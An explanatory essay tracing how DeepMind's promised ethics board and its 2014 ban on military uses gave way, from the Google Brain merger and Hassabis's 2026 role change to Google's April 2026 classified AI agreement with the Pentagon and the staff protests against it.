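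One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more window dressing than oversight, according to several people who knew about it. They said Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, defended it on the record, arguing that members could speak openly because they had no duty of confidentiality. Both could be right, because the panel was free to criticise the company but had no power to stop Google from taking the division over.

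### The end of the talks

In April 2021 Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the negotiations were over, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks* repeats their account. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. The Verge identifies the board as the Advanced Technology Review Council, reportedly Google's highest review board.

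The companies confirmed some of this. Google said that Suleyman, who had moved there from DeepMind, sat on the council, and DeepMind said that its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, would join him. DeepMind's spokesperson told The Verge that it had "discussed and explored different structures" with Alphabet over the years, and that it had "operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support". Neither company explained what had happened to the board in the 2014 agreement, or whether the agreement was still in force.

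The new council may well have done more than the old board, since it had real projects to review and members with the authority to stop them. But the founders had wanted a body that could refuse Google, and now Google's executives reviewed the projects.

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Hassabis wrote in the announcement from Google DeepMind (2023) that he was "incredibly excited" to lead the combined unit, which would work closely with Google's product teams. He was now responsible for the AI in Google's products as well as research. At lunch he had told Ahmed he had to choose between building AI and building a huge business, but for the three years after the merger he helped do both.

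When Google DeepMind announced its AGI safety paper in April 2025, it described two internal groups that review its work, both led by its own employees. The Responsibility and Safety Council, which Ibrahim chaired with Helen King, another executive, checks projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, studies the most extreme risks and recommends safety measures.

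### August 2026

Hassabis became chair and Alphabet's chief scientist on 5 August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations. Kavukcuoglu is a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. Google DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. Hassabis still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

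Those facts come from Google's announcement, but their meaning is disputed. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three anonymous DeepMind engineers who thought the parent company was partly absorbing the lab and moving power to California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

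Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking gave a gentler account to Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*. They said that nobody had pushed him out, and that he had been handing work on Google's Gemini models to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year because he got little satisfaction from being a technology executive. This is plausible, since he had said in 2015 that he cared much more about the research. It is also compatible with what the engineers said, because his departure could reduce DeepMind's independence even if he left willingly.

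Some of the safeguards he described at lunch have held up better than others. DeepMind is still based in London, though the person who runs it is based elsewhere. Google says the lab has autonomy, but Google decides how much. There is no public sign that the ethics board he described ever governed anything.

### Is influence better than a board?

Hassabis has since come to think that influence from inside the company matters more than formal structures. He told staff in August that he wanted to "help influence what is to come". His new post gives him the standing and time to do this, but not daily control.

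His experience gives him good reasons for this view. If Hodson's source is right, the ethics board was backed by a contract, and it still came to nothing. OpenAI had a stronger structure, a nonprofit board with the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A board can have full legal authority and still lose if employees and investors oppose it. Someone the chief executive trusts may be able to change a decision before it comes to a vote.

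But influence lasts only as long as the people in charge want to listen, and Page, who listened to Hassabis, has left. Others at DeepMind have tried persuasion and failed. Alex Turner, who worked on its AI safety team for more than two years, resigned in June 2026 over a contract with the Pentagon. He wrote that he had argued against it internally for months and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. His case shows that an employee who fails to persuade the company can do little except leave, though it doesn't show that Hassabis, who is far more senior, would also fail.

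Dean left Google on the day Hassabis changed jobs. He and three colleagues founded Discovery Loop as a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Axios quotes him as saying that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. His reasoning is close to the objection Ahmed raised in 2015. Dean still needs Alphabet, Google's parent company, as an investor and supplier of computing power, but it does not own all of Discovery Loop.

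Hassabis still supports some formal structures. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* (2026) describes the standards body he proposed in July 2026, which would resemble FINRA, the body that polices American stockbrokers. Once its tests became compulsory, a company's executives could not simply ignore it. He seems to have lost faith in boards that companies set up to restrain themselves, which is reasonable given his experience with his own. That experience is a weaker reason to rely on influence instead, because he turned to influence only after Google had refused him a structure with any power.

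## What became of the promise to rule out military uses?

Murad Ahmed wrote in the Financial Times that the ethics board would, for example, "rule out any military uses". That wording is Ahmed's, and the quotation from Hassabis that follows is vaguer. Hassabis called such technologies "neutral in themselves" and added, "I don't want it to be neutral. I want it to be good." He was still choosing the board's members, so readers could not tell whether Google had already accepted a ban or Hassabis only expected the board to impose one.

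Google apparently agreed to rule out military uses when it bought DeepMind in 2014. According to Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis has said that under the acquisition agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". The journalist Billy Perrigo describes a pledge that covered "military or weapons purposes". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) put it to Hassabis that he had signed a contract to this effect, and Hassabis did not dispute it.

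Both versions cover DeepMind's technology but not the rest of Google. Hassabis's version is broader because it also rules out intelligence work. It is unclear whether anyone could waive the ban, or how it relates to the ethics and safety agreement that Hodson described, which concerned only AGI.

The ban hardly limited Google in 2014, when DeepMind was a small research laboratory and Google had other AI teams. Since the 2023 merger, Google DeepMind has built Gemini, Google's main AI model, so a ban on its technology would stop Google from selling its best AI to any army.

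### Narrower commitments

Google was free to do military work without DeepMind, and by 2018 it was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

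Google then published its company-wide AI Principles. It promised not to build or supply AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people or directly help injure them, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". These limits covered far more of Google than the 2014 ban but ruled out far fewer uses. Google said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

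A few weeks later Hassabis, his co-founders and DeepMind itself signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The signers promised that they would not help to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or "support" anyone else in doing so. These are weapons that select and attack human targets without a person deciding each attack. Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed too, but Google did not. The pledge bound Hassabis personally, wherever he worked, but did not stop him from helping armies in other ways.

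On 4 February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika announced that Google had revised its principles and dropped the promises about weapons and surveillance. Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) describes the deleted section as a prohibition on military use, which overstates its scope. Hassabis told Axios that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, "but some countries are building them".

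Two months later Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on military work to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said he didn't think so. He argued that the world had become much more dangerous, that no one could assume democratic values would win, and that openly available models had given everyone access to capable AI. For specialised work, he wanted Google to concentrate on what it did best, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, where he thought helping was "a moral duty".

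He also told Perrigo that "nothing's changed about our principles", saying that the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. The 2018 principles did include that test, but they also listed things Google would not do even if it thought they passed, and Hassabis had just helped to delete that list. In a longer account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner objects that people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later.

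### The agreement with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting", according to documents Biddle obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a staff platform that runs on Gemini. It had 1.5 million users by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*).

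The Pentagon then asked the companies to allow "any lawful use" of their models, including on classified networks. Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court. OpenAI and xAI reached agreements with the Pentagon.

At 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April 2026, Google signed a deal allowing its AI to be used in classified military work, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. A Pentagon official confirmed the deal in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), and Google confirmed that it had amended its contract. On 1 May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed Google among eight companies that would supply AI for "lawful operational use" on classified networks.

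Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the agreement. Its known terms come from a report by The Information, which relied on an anonymous source. Reuters, whose story Free Malaysia Today ran as *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026), could not verify the report. The deal reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", and armed forces use classified networks for work including mission planning and weapons targeting. Both sides agree that the system is not meant for, and "should not be used for", mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". But the agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" lawful government decisions about operations, according to the wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters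 when the government asks.

The limits seem to have little force because they use "should not", which expresses a shared view, rather than "shall not", which would have created a duty. The contract also reportedly leaves "appropriate" undefined. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's did not. He reads Google's contract as requiring the company to remove any safeguard in the model that stops the government from doing something lawful. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken its guarantee.

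The word "lawful" does not exclude some uses that readers might expect it to. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can lawfully buy people's data from brokers and have AI assemble it into detailed profiles. No American law bans autonomous weapons as such.

### What the staff did

Turner had started organising in February, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic its ultimatum. More than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed his petition asking Dean to stop any similar deal, according to his newsletter, turntrout. A separate letter asked Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work altogether. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 600 people from across Google signed that letter, including over 20 directors and vice presidents. The letter went public on the day Google signed the deal.

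Turner also wrote 25 pages of alternative terms. By his account, they would have set two binding limits. A person would have had to keep appropriate control over each use of force against a target, and the government could not have used Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people it was not already investigating. A neutral auditor, acceptable to both sides, would have checked compliance. The terms would still have allowed missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. Inside Google, a seven-person body would have reviewed military deals. Google could have overruled its advice, but would have had to report each such decision to its AI staff annually.

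Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him on to their subordinates, and he writes that he never received the senior staff's assessment. He learned of the deal late at night from a group chat, and left on 9 June without another job.

This is one man's account of a campaign he lost, and he withholds most of the private conversations. He can't know what Hassabis or Dean said to Pichai. He infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because he thinks a threat would have produced at least one binding term. That is plausible, but Pichai could also have received the threat and refused to concede anything. Dean did publicly support Anthropic's lawsuit.

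Google has defended the agreement in general terms. A spokesperson told Reuters that giving the Pentagon API access to its commercial models was "a responsible approach to supporting national security", and that Google still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. The supplier can normally check what customers are doing, but Turner doubts that Google could read requests on a classified network. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that staying engaged with governments would "help democracies benefit from responsible technologies", according to The Verge Today's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026).

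The protest did not work as it had in 2018. The open letter reached about a thousand signatures, but an anonymous DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists, which made organising harder, and that layoffs had weakened the staff's position. A director resigned in June, saying that management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*). In October, two researchers' departures drew new attention to the agreement (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*).

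### Did anyone break a promise?

Turner says that Google DeepMind broke its founding promise. If Hassabis described the 2014 terms correctly, Turner is right, because Google DeepMind develops Gemini and the American military uses it. As DeepMind's owner, Google may have been able to change the contract, but the promise would still be broken for employees who had joined DeepMind because of it.

The promise was broken before the agreement of April 2026. GenAI.mil was already incompatible with a ban on "any military uses", which would cover a Pentagon clerk asking Gemini to summarise a memo. Perrigo wrote in April 2025 that Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the American and Israeli militaries.

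The charge is harder to prove for the 2018 pledge. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon has used Gemini in a lethal autonomous weapon, and the DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that such models are too large and slow to run on a drone. They could still help select targets from a data centre. Turner argues that building the best AI you can for a military that wants such weapons, after your employer has given up the right to restrict its use, amounts to supporting them. This is a very broad reading of "support", because by the same reasoning a company that sold the Pentagon ordinary computers would be supporting them too. Unlike computer makers, though, Hassabis signed the pledge, and he may now have no way of finding out whether his work is going into the weapons he promised not to support.

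Google had withdrawn the relevant part of its 2018 principles 14 months before it signed, so signing did not break them. It withdrew that part openly, and the original document had said that the company would adapt its approach as it learned. A fairer criticism is that Hassabis said nothing had changed, which was untrue. The agreement also fits poorly with the test he says remains, because Google can judge whether military use of Gemini does more good than harm overall but can't weigh individual uses it never hears about.

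### Was the change justified?

There is a strong argument that the ban Hassabis set in 2014 was too broad. It would have stopped DeepMind from helping a democratic country's army to defend its networks or detect a biological attack. If hostile states are using AI for the same kinds of work, abstaining puts that country at a disadvantage. The ban is a good example of the problem Hassabis described to Sebastian Mallaby when he said it is "not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance", because people will probably draw the lines in the wrong places.

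The conduct of Google's rivals strengthens the argument. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, and by September 2026 it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A refusal by Google might likewise have changed only whose model the Pentagon used. The clause that denies Google a veto can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a government but not Pichai. Many people who distrust the Pentagon would still not want a technology company deciding which military operations may go ahead.

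These are good reasons for Google to work with the military, but weaker reasons to accept these terms. Google could help with cyber defence and biosecurity, the examples Hassabis gave, without a contract that allows any lawful use. A supplier can also refuse to sell its product for autonomous targeting without claiming a veto over what the military does by other means.

His point about openly available models does not help his case much either. If those models are good enough for the Pentagon, it did not need Google, and Google could have declined without endangering any democracy. But if Gemini is better in ways that matter to soldiers, Google had bargaining power. It would have had more if it had stood with Anthropic in February, though Turner accepts that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon anyway.

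The Pentagon has said it has no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, binding limits on both would have barely constrained it. It has asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 budget, according to The Next Web. People can still supervise autonomous systems, so the request doesn't prove the assurance false, but it suggests that the wording of the limits will matter.

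Google has shown that it can refuse military work when it knows what the work is. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop software for drone swarms. The official reason was a lack of resources, but records Bloomberg saw showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The reported terms of the April agreement don't require the Pentagon to tell Google when it uses Gemini for something similar.
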